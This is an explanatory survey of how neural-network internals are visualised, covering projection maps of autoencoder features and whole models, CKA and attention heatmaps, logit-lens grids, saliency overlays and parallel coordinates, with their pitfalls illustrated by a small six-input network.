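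The user can then test a feature on new text, or strengthen or weaken it to see how the model's output changes. These checks are important because the descriptions can be misleading. One feature was described as "references to plants and plant-related topics", but it also responded strongly to "plant" meaning a factory. In another session, three more features responded to the names of superheroes, but they were in clusters labelled technical, medical and scientific, so a user who browsed only the area around the pin would have missed them.

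Twelve students with experience of language-model research tried the system and rated the map an average of 4.5 out of 5 for helping them understand how features were distributed. One complained that the map did not separate relevant features from irrelevant ones enough. The study did not compare the map with a plain ranked list or score whether people found the right features, so it is evidence only that they liked the map.

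*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) reduces the clutter by first showing a few representative features, as circles sized by how many features each represents. Selecting some of them opens a more detailed map of the features they represent. Exploring 36,864 features of the small model SmolLM2 this way led to a rare feature for dashes and list markers. However, some feature descriptions mention double angle brackets, which the researchers' prompt had used to mark the active word in each text. One small group on the map consists of such "placeholder markers" and may reflect the prompt more than SmolLM2.

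UMAP also adds errors. In *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) show only features that match a chosen list of concepts, and put a second view beside the UMAP plot. Their system builds this view by covering the features with overlapping balls in the original space, drawing each ball as a node, and connecting two nodes if their balls share a feature. Two features about music albums were nearest neighbours in the original space and shared a ball, but UMAP placed them apart.

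Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, list pairs of similar features instead of drawing a map. They include a pair if the cosine between the two features' directions is above a threshold, initially 0.40, so that an expert can judge whether the features divide one concept arbitrarily. In one pair, one feature responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "static", and the other only to "state". Each feature looked fine by itself, and the problem was visible only when the two were compared.

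Three experts each diagnosed between 85 and 106 features of a larger Gemma 2 model by hand, and a classifier extended their judgments to all 16,384. By these labels, only 45% to 51% of the features had adequate descriptions, and another 43% to 46% responded to texts with no common pattern. These figures are rough. When compared with labels that one of the researchers later gave 233 features with help from a language model, the experts' own labels scored 0.60 to 0.65, where 1 is perfect, and the classifier's scored only 0.23 to 0.29, although the comparison included a disproportionate number of difficult features. If the shares are approximately right, a map based on descriptions gives a precise position to thousands of features that have no clear meaning.

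### Maps of whole models

An item on a map can also be an entire model. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) records the log-probability that each of 1,018 language models assigns to each of 10,000 texts. Two models are close if they assign high probability to the same texts. After the averages for each model and each text are subtracted, the squared distance between two models, divided by the number of texts, approximates twice their Kullback–Leibler divergence. Here, this divergence measures how much longer a text's encoding becomes when it uses the wrong model's probabilities. The published map applies t-SNE to the log-probabilities without subtracting these averages, so a model's overall skill at predicting text also affects its position.

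Models from the same family mostly cluster together, and models for writing code form a separate region. A 2026 follow-up, *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, found similar clusters by family using the probabilities that models assign to responses to prompts.

The t-SNE map does not reliably show how close a model's neighbours are. The nearest neighbour of Meta's Llama 3 8B is practically a copy, with a divergence of 0.000 bits per byte of text. The nearest neighbour of Google's CodeGemma 2B is 2.5 bits per byte away. t-SNE gives both models the same effective number of neighbours, so both can appear to have close neighbours on the map.

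### Comparing the maps of two models

Suppose a second network matches the six-input example except that h1 and h2 are swapped. The distance table is the same, but in a PCA plot that always has h1 increasing to the right, the two groups change sides and every point moves 8.5 to 14.2 units. With t-SNE, a new random start alone can rotate the map. Movement between two maps is therefore not evidence that the models differ.

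*Emblaze* (Sivaraman, Wu and Perer, 2022) addresses this in two ways. It shifts, rotates and scales each map to fit the others as closely as possible (Procrustes alignment). It can also draw the maps with AlignedUMAP, a variant of UMAP that constrains them to stay similar. This removes much of the spurious movement, but it could also hide some real change.

The tool therefore measures change in the original spaces, as the share of an item's nearest neighbours (100 by default) that differ between the two models. As the points move from one map to the other, those with more changed neighbours leave thicker, darker trails. In a comparison of word embeddings trained on Google News and on Twitter, a group of words about drugs split up. On Twitter, the group gained "weed" and "acid" as neighbours and lost "narcotic" and "amphetamines". This approach fits the practice of nine embedding experts interviewed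 by Sivaraman and colleagues. All nine had used methods such as t-SNE, but many distrusted the plots, and checking nearest neighbours in the original space was one of their most common methods.

Two models can have the same neighbours and still behave differently. If h3's 0s and 1s were swapped, every distance in the six-input example would stay the same. Both maps would match perfectly, and so would every list of neighbours, but the network would give the opposite answer to every input.

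These comparisons also require both maps to show the same items. Krug and colleagues followed one network through training. Because its neurons were the same throughout, they could compute the layout from the last of 1,875 saved states and use it for all the earlier ones. The features of two separately trained autoencoders do not match one to one, so a reader cannot follow a point from one map to the other. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares UMAP plots of feature directions from models that detect suicidal thoughts in text, and uses the plots only for exploration.

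## Heatmaps: similarity tables, attention and saliency

A heatmap is a grid or image with cells coloured by value. It gives every number its own cell, whereas projections and similarity layouts position items to fit the data. For example, no layout in any number of dimensions can fit all the signed correlations between the four hidden units, but a 16-cell heatmap shows them all.

The person drawing a heatmap chooses the order of the rows and columns, how to rescale the values before colouring them (normalisation), and the colour scale. Any of these choices can hide a pattern in the data.

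### Row order

Both heatmaps below show the distances between the inputs in the six-input example. Darker cells mark shorter distances: █ is below 5, ▓ is 5 to 8, ▒ is 8 to 12 and ░ is above 12.

| | A | D | B | E | C | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | █ | ▒ | ▓ | ░ | █ | ░ |
| D | ▒ | █ | ▒ | █ | ▒ | █ |
| B | ▓ | ▒ | █ | ▒ | █ | ░ |
| E | ░ | █ | ▒ | █ | ▒ | ▓ |
| C | █ | ▒ | █ | ▒ | █ | ▒ |
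| F | ░ | █ | ░ | ▓ | ▒ | █ |

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | █ | ▓ | █ | ▒ | ░ | ░ |
| B | ▓ | █ | █ | ▒ | ▒ | ░ |
| C | █ | █ | █ | ▒ | ▒ | ▒ |
| D | ▒ | ▒ | ▒ | █ | █ | █ |
| E | ░ | ▒ | ▒ | █ | █ | ▓ |
| F | ░ | ░ | ▒ | █ | ▓ | █ |

The first heatmap looks like a rough chequerboard. In the second, the two groups form dark blocks along the diagonal. Of the 720 possible orders, only 72 keep both groups together, so a random order has a 1 in 10 chance of showing the blocks. With two groups of ten items each, the chance is about 1 in 92,000.

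People therefore usually sort the rows, either by a known label or by hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the two closest items or groups. If the distance between groups is the distance between their closest members, clustering would join B with C and D with E at 3.46, add A to the first pair and F to the second at 4.12, and join the two groups at 8.54. These merges form a tree, and listing the inputs in the tree's order produces the blocks. The two branches at each of the five merges can swap places, so the tree allows 32 orders.

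Sorting also makes random data look more organised, because it moves small distances towards the diagonal. So a faint block in a sorted heatmap is weak evidence of a group.

### Normalisation and the colour scale

A colour scale assigns a colour to each position between 0 and 1, so the value t first has to become such a position:

position = (t − p₀) / (p₁ − p₀)

Values below p₀ get the first colour and values above p₁ get the last. For the activations in the six-input example, p₀ and p₁ can be 0 and 10 for the whole table, or each column's own minimum and maximum. Scaling by column changes only h3 and h4, because h1 and h2 already run from 0 to 10. In the table below, ░ marks a position under 0.25, ▒ under 0.5, ▓ under 0.75 and █ anything higher.

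| Input | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 | h3, own scale | h4, own scale | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ░ | █ | ░ | ▓ | ░ | █ | no |
| B | ░ | █ | ░ | ░ | █ | ░ | yes |
| C | ░ | █ | ░ | ▒ | ░ | ▓ | no |
| D | █ | ░ | ░ | ▒ | █ | ▓ | yes |
| E | █ | ░ | ░ | ░ | ░ | ░ | no |
| F | █ | ░ | ░ | ▓ | █ | █ | yes |

On the shared scale, h3 looks constant, but on its own scale it matches the output in every row. The heatmap now shows the two groups, that h2 mirrors h1, and the unit behind the decision. No single projection or layout showed all three.

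The match between h3 and the output is only a correlation. In a layer of 1,000 units that switched between 0 and 1 at random, about 16 would match any given set of six answers by chance. Scaling each column separately also hides differences in size between columns. The darkest cells stand for 10 in h1 and for 1 in h3, and a unit that varied by only a thousandth would look just as vivid.

Extreme values cause another problem. If a seventh input had an h1 of 100, the first six would all fall in the lowest tenth of the scale and look alike. Setting p₁ back to 10 fixes this, but then 10 and 100 have the same colour. Values that can be positive or negative need a diverging scale, with a neutral colour at zero and a different hue on each side. If the scale runs from −2 to 10 and the neutral colour is in the middle, at 4, a value of 0 looks negative.

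Even with good settings, people read values from colour poorly, as the experiment by Lee and colleagues showed, so it helps to print the number in each cell of a small heatmap.

### Comparing layers with centred kernel alignment

Researchers often draw a heatmap with a network's layers along both sides, to see where the network changes its representation of the inputs. They first need a single number for how similar two layers are, even if the layers have different numbers of units. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA) for this. Its most common form has four steps:

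1. Run the same inputs through both layers and subtract each unit's mean activation.
2. For each layer, take every pair of inputs, multiply their activations unit by unit and add up the products. This gives two similarity tables, K and L, with one row and one column per input.
3. Multiply each cell of K by the matching cell of L and add up the results.
4. Divide by the size of the two tables, so that the result lies between 0 and 1:

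CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

Rotating a layer's activations or multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change the similarity score. Some earlier measures were also unaffected by any other reversible linear change, such as stretching the activations in one direction. Kornblith and colleagues proved that such a measure gives the same score to every layer with at least as many independent directions as there are inputs, so it can't distinguish wide layers from one another.

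One test of CKA used ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. For each layer of one network, the most similar layer in another should be the one at the same depth. CKA identified that layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and at most 15.1% for methods based on canonical correlation. In a transformer, where all the layers had the same width, the older methods also did reasonably well.

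The heatmaps also revealed redundant layers. In a network with each layer repeated eight times, more than half of the layers closely resembled the last one. Simple classifiers trained on each layer's output confirmed this, because their accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

### What CKA misses

A large bright block in such a heatmap can come from a few unusual inputs. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, studied blocks in very deep or wide image classifiers. A small group of images activated the layers in the block far more strongly than the rest and dominated the first principal component. These images had blue backgrounds in one training run and white backgrounds in another. When the researchers left out the 10% most dominant images, the block disappeared in all three runs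 of one network. In one of these runs, leaving out 1% was enough.

This can happen because CKA, like PCA, gives more weight to directions with more variance. In the six-input example, the CKA between the full hidden layer and a copy without h3 is 0.99997, even though h3 is the only unit that affects the answer. The CKA between the full layer and h3 alone is only 0.11.

The score can also fall when nothing important has changed. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) proved that moving a single point far enough can make CKA very low in a large dataset. In the six-input example, moving one input very far along h1 lowers the CKA between the original and altered layers to 0.11 to 0.35, depending on which input moves. The network's answers stay the same because they don't depend on h1.

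Davari and colleagues then retrained a network to produce heatmaps of their choice while keeping its outputs as close as possible to the original outputs. The heatmaps formed recognisable shapes, including a Christmas tree, a carrot and a sword. Accuracy fell from 85.9% to 85.3% at worst. Such pictures are unlikely to arise by accident, but they show that networks with nearly the same accuracy can have completely different heatmaps.

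CKA can also be well above zero when the inputs in two tables don't match. Shuffling the rows in one copy of the six-input table destroys the match, but the average CKA between the shuffled and original tables is still 0.27. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that this chance level rises with the number of units relative to the number of inputs, so wide models look more alike than narrow ones. Many studies also report only the best match among all pairs of layers, which favours deep models because they have more pairs.

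Their remedy is to shuffle the inputs many times, recompute the score each time, and count only similarity above a high percentile of the shuffled scores. If a study reports the best match, the search for it has to be repeated for each shuffle. They applied this to the claim that, as they grow, image and language models come to represent the world in the same way. Most of the apparent convergence in measures such as CKA disappeared, but the models' representations still matched in which items were close neighbours.

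Other researchers have tried to correct the estimate itself. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) offers a version of CKA that reduces the error from measuring only some of the inputs and units. In *Centered Kernel Distance*, Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove that no estimator can completely remove the bias of CKA. They study a related distance that has an unbiased estimator. The square of this distance is the squared difference between the two centred similarity tables, averaged over pairs of inputs.

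CKA heatmaps remain common in work on language models. *Sliding-Window Merging for Compacting Patch-Redundant Layers in LLMs* (2025) found a block of similar middle layers in three Llama-family models, while the first two layers and the last one differed from the rest. It treats the block as a sign that some layers are redundant and could be merged to shrink the model. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026), which is also about compressing language models, uses a simpler similarity measure by default and CKA for four of its 13 models.

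High CKA alone doesn't justify removing a layer. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) points out that two layers with high CKA preserve a similar geometry, but one need not be a copy of the other. The example without h3 shows how much can depend on the small remaining difference. A direct test is to merge or remove the layers and measure the model's performance.

### Attention maps

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, use attention to move information between tokens. Each attention head calculates how much token i takes from token j:

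aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

Here qᵢ and kⱼ are lists of d numbers that the head computes from the activations of tokens i and j, and the sum runs over every token that i can draw on. The weights for each token i add up to 1. The head then outputs Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, where vⱼ is a third list computed from token j. An attention map is a heatmap of the weights aᵢⱼ, with one row for each receiving token i and one column for each source token j.

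The brightest words in an attention heatmap may not be the reasons for a prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this on the text models of the time, many of which had a single attention layer. For a negative film review, they constructed a very different set of attention weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. Randomly shuffling the weights also often changed the output very little.

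One possible reason is that the layers below had already mixed information from the whole text into every position. If all the v's are similar, any weighted average of them is also similar. The weights did better in simple models that processed each word separately before averaging.

Critics, including Wiegreffe and Pinter, disputed the conclusion. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) repeats the reply that "existence does not entail exclusivity", meaning that attention can offer one explanation even if other weights would give the same answer. This is a fair objection to the claim that an explanation must be unique, but it doesn't show that the highlighted words mattered. Showing that requires changing the input or the model.

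Serrano and Smith (2019) ran such a test by removing parts of the attention and seeing how soon the decision changed. According to *Staying True to Your Word* (2020), they concluded that attention is not a fail-safe indicator of importance. This may be because a token's contribution to the output is its weight multiplied by its value. A token with a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.1 adds 0.09, while one with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5 adds 0.5. One of the improvements listed in *Order in the Court* (2021) therefore takes the size of the values into account.

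Attention weights also have no sign, so "dull" and "brilliant" in a film review could both be bright in the heatmap. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) criticises earlier tests for measuring only how important a word is, not whether it counts for or against the prediction.

People's approval is a poor substitute for these tests. *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (2019) trained a model's attention to look more sensible and collected about 700 judgments comparing it with ordinary attention. People preferred the trained version 34.7% of the time and the ordinary one 18.0%, and the rest were ties. Yet finding the most influential word by going through the trained weights took 17 attempts on average, more than searching at random.

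The 2025 work on predicting which laws apply to a legal case still uses attention as an explanation, but checks it by removing the sentences with the most attention and seeing how the prediction changes. This is a sensible compromise, because the heatmap helps readers find sentences that may matter, and removing them tests whether they affect the prediction.

### Layer-by-token grids

A layer-by-token grid shows what a language model's activations resemble at each depth. The columns are the tokens of the text (words or pieces of words), and the rows are the layers, usually with the input at the bottom. Each cell contains a token, and the cell's colour shows that token's probability. The logit lens is an early example.

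Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues (2025), in *InTraVisTo*, describe how to fill a cell. Take the list of activations x at that layer and position, divide it by its typical size, multiply it by a decoder W, and turn the resulting scores into probabilities:

P(token) = softmax( x / √(Σxᵢ²/d) · W )

The decoder has one column per token in the vocabulary, d is the length of x, and softmax is the exponential formula used in attention. The cell shows the most probable token.

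The word decoded from an activation can depend on which table decodes it. A model uses an input table to turn tokens into activations and an output table to turn final activations into predictions, though in some models the two are the same. The input table gives more readable words in early layers and the output table in late ones. Brunello and colleagues therefore blend them by default, weighting the input table by 1 − l/L and the output table by l/L in layer l of L.

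Each cell shows a word even when the probability is spread over hundreds of candidates, so the colour matters. The tool can also base the colour on entropy, which is higher when the probability is more spread out. Even a word with high probability is only the tool's translation of a middle layer, which the model itself never decodes.

Brunello and colleagues illustrate the grid with a mistake by Mistral 7B, an open language model. Asked to reverse the number 13843234, it wrote 43234381 instead of 43234831. In the column for the first wrong digit, a 3, the probabilities jumped about one layer later than for the correct digits and stayed lower. The grid can also show what a single part of a layer adds. In the fourth layer from the end, one part's contribution decoded to the correct digit, 8, but the model still wrote 3.

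The researchers then inserted the numbers for "8" into the activations before the mistake. The model wrote 432348313, with the first eight digits now correct but an extra 3 at the end. This shows that changing the activations there can correct the digit, but not that the mistake began there. The extra digit suggests that the edit disturbed something else.

### Saliency overlays

A saliency overlay colours the parts of an image estimated to be important to a classifier's output. The simplest method estimates importance from the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly. Other methods hide parts of the image and measure the resulting change in the output.

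Grad-CAM, a widely used method, works on a late layer that still has a rough grid of image positions. It averages the gradient of the class score over all positions to get a weight αₖ for each channel k (a grid of activations for one pattern). At each position it then computes

saliency = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ)

where Aₖ is the activation of channel k there. Finally, it enlarges the result to the size of the image. The blurred edges of a Grad-CAM overlay therefore come from the coarse grid, and say nothing precise about the outline of the object.

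A program that finds objects or edges could produce a map covering the dog in a picture of a dog without using any information about the classifier. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested for this problem in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced an image classifier's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared the maps before and after. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, as maps that depend on the trained weights should. Maps from guided backpropagation, which passes only positive signals back through the network, changed little even with the higher layers randomised. In a second test, they compared maps from ordinary networks with maps from networks trained on shuffled labels.

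The six-input example illustrates the first test. The gradient of the score for "yes" with respect to each hidden unit is that unit's output weight, so randomizing the output weights changes the gradient map. A heatmap of the activations would stay the same, as would a PCA plot, so it could not explain how the network decides.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) later showed that meaningless noise can easily pass the test. They also found that strongly active channels tend to keep a strong influence when only the layers above them are random, so even a good method may give partly similar maps. A map that doesn't change at all is still suspicious, but ranking methods by how much their maps change is unreliable.

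### How people judge saliency overlays

How a saliency map is drawn also affects what people conclude from it. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, asked 90 people whether Grad-CAM maps matched the object in a photo. A third saw heatmaps, a third saw contour lines and a third saw plain masks, which only show where saliency is above a threshold. Each person judged 60 maps that didn't fit the object well. A third covered too much, a third covered too little and the rest partly overlapped the object.

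For each map, participants saw nine versions with different settings, such as the threshold or the limits p₀ and p₁ of the colour scale, and selected all those that captured the object. They tolerated extra saliency in the background more than missing parts of the object, accepting an average of 3.59 versions of maps that covered too much and 2.41 of maps that covered too little.

This was most pronounced with heatmaps and contours. For maps that covered too much, people accepted 3.90 versions as heatmaps, 4.24 as contours and 2.63 as masks. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the extra detail in heatmaps and contours let people dismiss the weaker regions, which a mask makes look as important as the rest. In heatmaps, the lower limit of the colour scale influenced people's judgments most. Raising it hides weak saliency, so a designer can make a sprawling map look focused without changing the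 explanation.

Participants judged only whether the map fitted the object, and most had no known background in AI. The results therefore don't show which drawing helps people understand a classifier. For example, if a classifier relies on the grass in a photo of a dog, a map that fits the dog badly may be accurate.

### Colouring regions of a rule-based model

Heatmaps of attributions can also cover a whole dataset. In *XALIGN* (2026), Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues explain a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. Each row of their heatmap is an input variable, and each column is a range of its values. Red cells mark ranges that push the prediction towards a chosen class on average, and blue cells mark ranges that push it away. A square in each cell shows how many of the rules extracted from the trees involve that range. Heatmaps for three attribution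 methods appear side by side.

The test used a standard dataset of 1,000 loan applicants and a forest of 200 trees. All three methods linked long loans and large amounts to bad credit risk, and the rules mostly agreed with them. For applicants with other instalment plans, the three methods agreed with each other but the rules indicated the opposite, a conflict that a single heatmap would not have shown.

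The squares need careful reading because each rule counts once, whether it applies to hundreds of cases or to two. In a second dataset, about ice in clouds, the minimum height of a cloud region had large squares but mostly pale cells. Averaging can also make a cell pale when a variable has strong effects in opposite directions for different cases.

Three experts tried the system on the cloud data. All agreed they could identify the variables behind a prediction, but only one agreed they understood why the model made it, and the other two were unsure. The experts said the combined effects of variables were hard to see, which is a natural limit of a heatmap with one variable per row.

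### The cost of showing every cell

A heatmap of pairwise values needs a cell for every pair, so its area grows with the square of the number of items. Six items take 36 cells, and 1,000 take a million. On a screen 1,080 pixels high, a square heatmap of 10,000 items would have about 86 cells per pixel, so the software would have to average or skip cells. A scatterplot of the same items needs only 10,000 points.

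Attention maps reach this limit quickly. A 1,000-token text produces a million cells for one head, and a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 such maps for that text. People usually look at a few heads or an average over many, so a pattern in the chosen map may be absent from most of the others.

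## Parallel coordinates: one axis per variable, one line per item

A parallel coordinates plot gives each variable its own vertical axis and draws each item as a broken line that crosses every axis at the item's value. It shows the same table as a heatmap of activations, but it encodes the values by position, which people read more accurately than colour. Drawings of this type appeared in American statistical atlases in the 1880s, and the mathematician Alfred Inselberg popularised them in 1985 with an article on their geometry. (Some drawings of neural networks also have columns joined by lines, but there a line is a connection between two units.)

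For the six-input example, the axes could be the four hidden units and the output, with "no" at the bottom of the output axis and "yes" at the top. If each axis runs from its variable's minimum to its maximum, the lines cross the axes at these heights, in percent of the axis:

| Input | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 90 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
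| C | 20 | 80 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| D | 80 | 20 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| E | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The lines for A, B and C start close together near the bottom and rise steeply to h2, while those for D, E and F start near the top and fall. All six lines cross at a single point between these two axes.

### Lines that meet in a point

That crossing follows from a general rule. Put the h1 axis at horizontal position 0 and the h2 axis at position 1, with the same scale on both. An item with h1 = u and h2 = mu + b becomes a segment from height u to height mu + b. At horizontal position t, the height of the segment is

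(1 − t)u + t(mu + b) = u(1 − t + tm) + tb

The u term disappears when t = 1/(1 − m), so every segment has the height b/(1 − m) at that position. Items that lie on one straight line in a scatterplot therefore have segments that all pass through one point in parallel coordinates, provided that m is not 1. This is called the point-line duality, because a point in the scatterplot becomes a line in parallel coordinates and a line becomes a point.

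In the six-input example, h2 = 10 − h1, so m = −1 and b = 10. The lines therefore cross at t = 1/2, halfway between the axes, at height 10/2 = 5. Conversely, a crossing at position t and height y means m = 1 − 1/t and b = y/t, which here gives −1 and 10 again.

When m is negative, the lines cross between the axes and form an X. When m is between 0 and 1, the crossing lies to the right of both axes, and when m is above 1, it lies to the left. At m = 1, the segments are parallel. Readers can therefore recognise a negative correlation by its crossing, but have to judge a positive one by how nearly parallel the lines are. Uncorrelated variables, such as h1 and h4, produce crossings scattered across the space between the axes. In real data, the lines of a strong negative correlation usually cross in a narrow waist rather than at a single point, because the items fall only roughly on a straight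 line.

Giving each axis its own scale hides the slope. Points on any exact rising line then become parallel horizontal segments, and points on any exact falling line become segments that cross halfway between the axes, at mid-height. The reader can still see the direction of the relation and how exact it is, but has to work out the slope from the numbers on the axes.

### Is the display lossless?

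*Survey of Explainable Machine Learning with Visual and Granular Methods beyond Quasi-explanations* (Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai, 2020) describes parallel coordinates as lossless. A reader can recover all of an item's values from its line and calculate the distance between two items. On a shared scale, the lines for A and B are 1, 1, 1 and 6 units apart on the four axes, so the distance is √39, the same as in the original table. But the plot of the first two principal components keeps almost nothing of h3.

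The claim is true of a single line, but a plot contains many lines, and three things determine how much of the data a reader can get from it.

The order of the axes matters because people can compare two variables directly only if their axes are neighbours. Five axes form 10 pairs, but one drawing puts only 4 of them side by side, so a random order has a 40% chance of placing h3 next to the output. If the two are neighbours, three flat lines run along the bottom and three along the top, and the network's rule is obvious. If h3 is the first axis and the output is the last, the reader has to follow every line across three other axes. For a layer of 1,000 units, a random order places a given unit next to the output only about 0.2% of the time, and showing every pair side by side would take more than 500 drawings.

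The choice of scale also affects how the plot looks, as it does in a heatmap. On a shared scale from 0 to 10, the h3 values span only a tenth of the axis height. On its own scale, h3 fills the axis, but the gaps between lines no longer show the original distances.

Lines can also hide each other, which is called overplotting. *StorySets* (2025), a paper on drawing uncertain sets, notes that the problem is especially obvious with discrete data. On the h3 axis, for example, three lines meet at the top and three at the bottom. If all the lines are the same colour, the reader can't tell which line arriving from h2 continues as which line towards h4. There are 6 ways to join the lines at each of the two points, so 36 different tables of activations produce the same drawing. *Explainable Machine Learning for Categorical and Mixed Data with Lossless Visualization* (2023) also finds that yes-or-no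 variables suit these plots badly, because they leave each axis empty between 0 and 1.

Continuous values seldom coincide exactly, but thousands of lines can still fill the space between two axes. Kovalerchuk and colleagues acknowledge this clutter and report that, at 48 and 96 variables, people found patterns more easily in a type of star-shaped plot than in parallel coordinates. The star-shaped plot uses half as many points per item, but both displays are lossless by the researchers' definition.

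### Brushing, reordering and bundling

Brushing removes ambiguity about which line is which. The reader selects a range on one axis, and the software highlights the lines that pass through it. Selecting h3 = 1 highlights B, D and F, which all end at "yes". Selecting low values of h1 highlights A, B and C, which end at different answers. In a printed plot, colouring the lines by output has a similar effect, because the reader can then compare any axis with the output, even if the two are not adjacent.

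With brushing and linking, items selected in one view are also highlighted in the others. Johansson and Forsell (2016), in *Evaluation of Parallel Coordinates*, describe an experiment in which 20 people performed ten analysis tasks using parallel coordinates and a matrix whose rows and columns they could reorder. Participants finished about 15% faster when the two views were linked.

Most software lets the user drag the axes into a new order, and some methods choose an order automatically, based on clusters, outliers or strong correlations between neighbouring axes. *Parallel Coordinate Order for High-Dimensional Data* (2019) mentions one that minimises the outliers between neighbours. In the six-input example, suppose the software maximises the sum of the absolute correlations between neighbouring axes. Every best order then places h1 next to h2 and h3 next to the output, so both relations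 become visible. This criterion wouldn't work for a network that outputs "yes" when exactly one of two units is on, because neither unit correlates with the output by itself if all four combinations are equally common. Johansson and Forsell note that researchers have proposed many automatic orders but know little about when to use them.

Bundling bends the lines between the axes so that lines from the same cluster run close together. Johansson and Forsell report an experiment by Palmas and colleagues in which people were more accurate with bundled lines, both at judging correlations (55 participants) and at following a group of items across several axes (82 participants). In an earlier 14-person study of a different method, bundling made no difference to judgments of correlation. Because bundled lines aren't straight, readers can no longer infer the slope from where they cross.

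Other remedies have done less well. Holten and van Wijk asked 20 people to count clusters in nine versions of the plot, including some with coloured, semi-transparent, curved or moving lines. Only the version with scatterplots added between the axes clearly improved on the standard plot.

### Comparing training settings with results

People who train models often use parallel coordinates to find out which settings worked. *CHOPT* (2018), a system for choosing training settings automatically, draws one line for each trained model. Each axis is a setting, such as the learning rate, and the last axis is the model's score. A user can brush the top of the score axis and follow the highlighted lines back to those models' settings. *LAMVI-2* (2018), a tool for comparing word-embedding models, has a similar arrangement. According to its description, an empty stretch of an axis also shows which values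 nobody has tried.

The number of axes is rarely a problem here. According to *HyperTendril* (2020), users in industry worked with about 5 settings on average and 16 at most. The number of lines is harder to manage because each tested combination of settings adds a line. People were not expected to load more than 30 to 40 models into LAMVI-2.

*ExaTune* (2026), a tool that explores training settings exhaustively, draws a line for every combination it has tested and colours the lines by rank. Testing a full grid makes comparisons fair, because each value of a setting occurs equally often with every combination of the others, but it also causes severe overplotting. Five settings with four values each give 1,024 runs, yet only 16 different segments can connect two neighbouring setting axes, so 64 runs share each segment. Unless the lines are transparent, only the colour of the last one drawn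 is visible.

When an automatic search chooses the combinations, the lines are uneven in another way, because the search tends to spend most of its runs on settings that did well early. If 90 of 100 runs used a low learning rate, most of the best runs will probably have a low learning rate too, even if the learning rate makes no difference. A reader should therefore compare the share of good runs at each value instead of counting the good lines.

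Ordinary parallel coordinates also require every item to have a value on every axis. When software assembles models from interchangeable parts, each with its own settings, some models lack settings that others have. *Conditional Parallel Coordinates* (2019) describes a version in which users can expand a part into extra axes, which apply only to the models that contain it.

### How each input variable moves a prediction

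In the plots so far, the height of a line shows the value of a variable, but the model may give that variable little weight. Rousseeuw (2025), in *Explainable Linear and Generalized Linear Models by the Predictions Plot*, scales each axis by the variable's effect on the prediction. The method applies to models that add up weighted input variables:

prediction = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

For each variable, the plot shows the term

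fⱼ = bⱼ(xⱼ − average of xⱼ)

which is the amount by which that variable raises or lowers the prediction compared with its average value. All terms have the same units as the prediction, so they can share a scale. The axes run from the term with the largest standard deviation to the one with the smallest, and a histogram on each axis shows how the term varies across the data. There are no lines between the axes by default, but the user can add one for a single case.

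Rousseeuw shows why this is needed with a formula that predicts a car's horsepower. The coefficient is −13.13 for length in metres, 2.466 for top speed in miles per hour and 0.063 for engine displacement in cubic centimetres. Length has the largest coefficient in magnitude, but its term has a standard deviation of 5.8 horsepower, compared with 68.4 for top speed and 91.8 for displacement. Because the coefficients depend on the units, they rank the variables in the reverse order of these standard deviations.

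A loan application shows how to read the plot for a single case. Rousseeuw fitted a logistic regression to 1,000 German loan applications. The sum of the model's terms is on a logarithmic scale, and the formula 1/(1 + e^(−sum)) converts it to a probability. The applicant in this example is a hypothetical 55-year-old woman who wants to borrow 6,000 over 36 months to buy a used car.

| Input variable | Term |
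|---|---|
| Purpose: used car | +1.03 |
| Age | +0.42 |
| Interest rate | +0.24 |
| Sex | +0.14 |
| Number of clients | +0.03 |
| Amount | −0.25 |
| Duration | −0.47 |

Before rounding, the terms add up to 1.127. Adding the average prediction of 0.960 gives 2.087, and 1/(1 + e^(−2.087)) is 0.89, so the model predicts an 89% chance of success. The loan's purpose has the largest effect. If its term were 0, the total would fall from 2.087 to 1.059 and the probability from 89% to 74%.

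Rousseeuw invented this case to show how an applicant could exploit the plot. A young man with a predicted chance of 48% sees that "used car" is the best purpose to state, asks for a shorter loan and has his mother apply in his place. The model's prediction rises to 89%, although the family may be just as likely to default as before. The plot correctly shows what changes the prediction, but those factors may not affect repayment.

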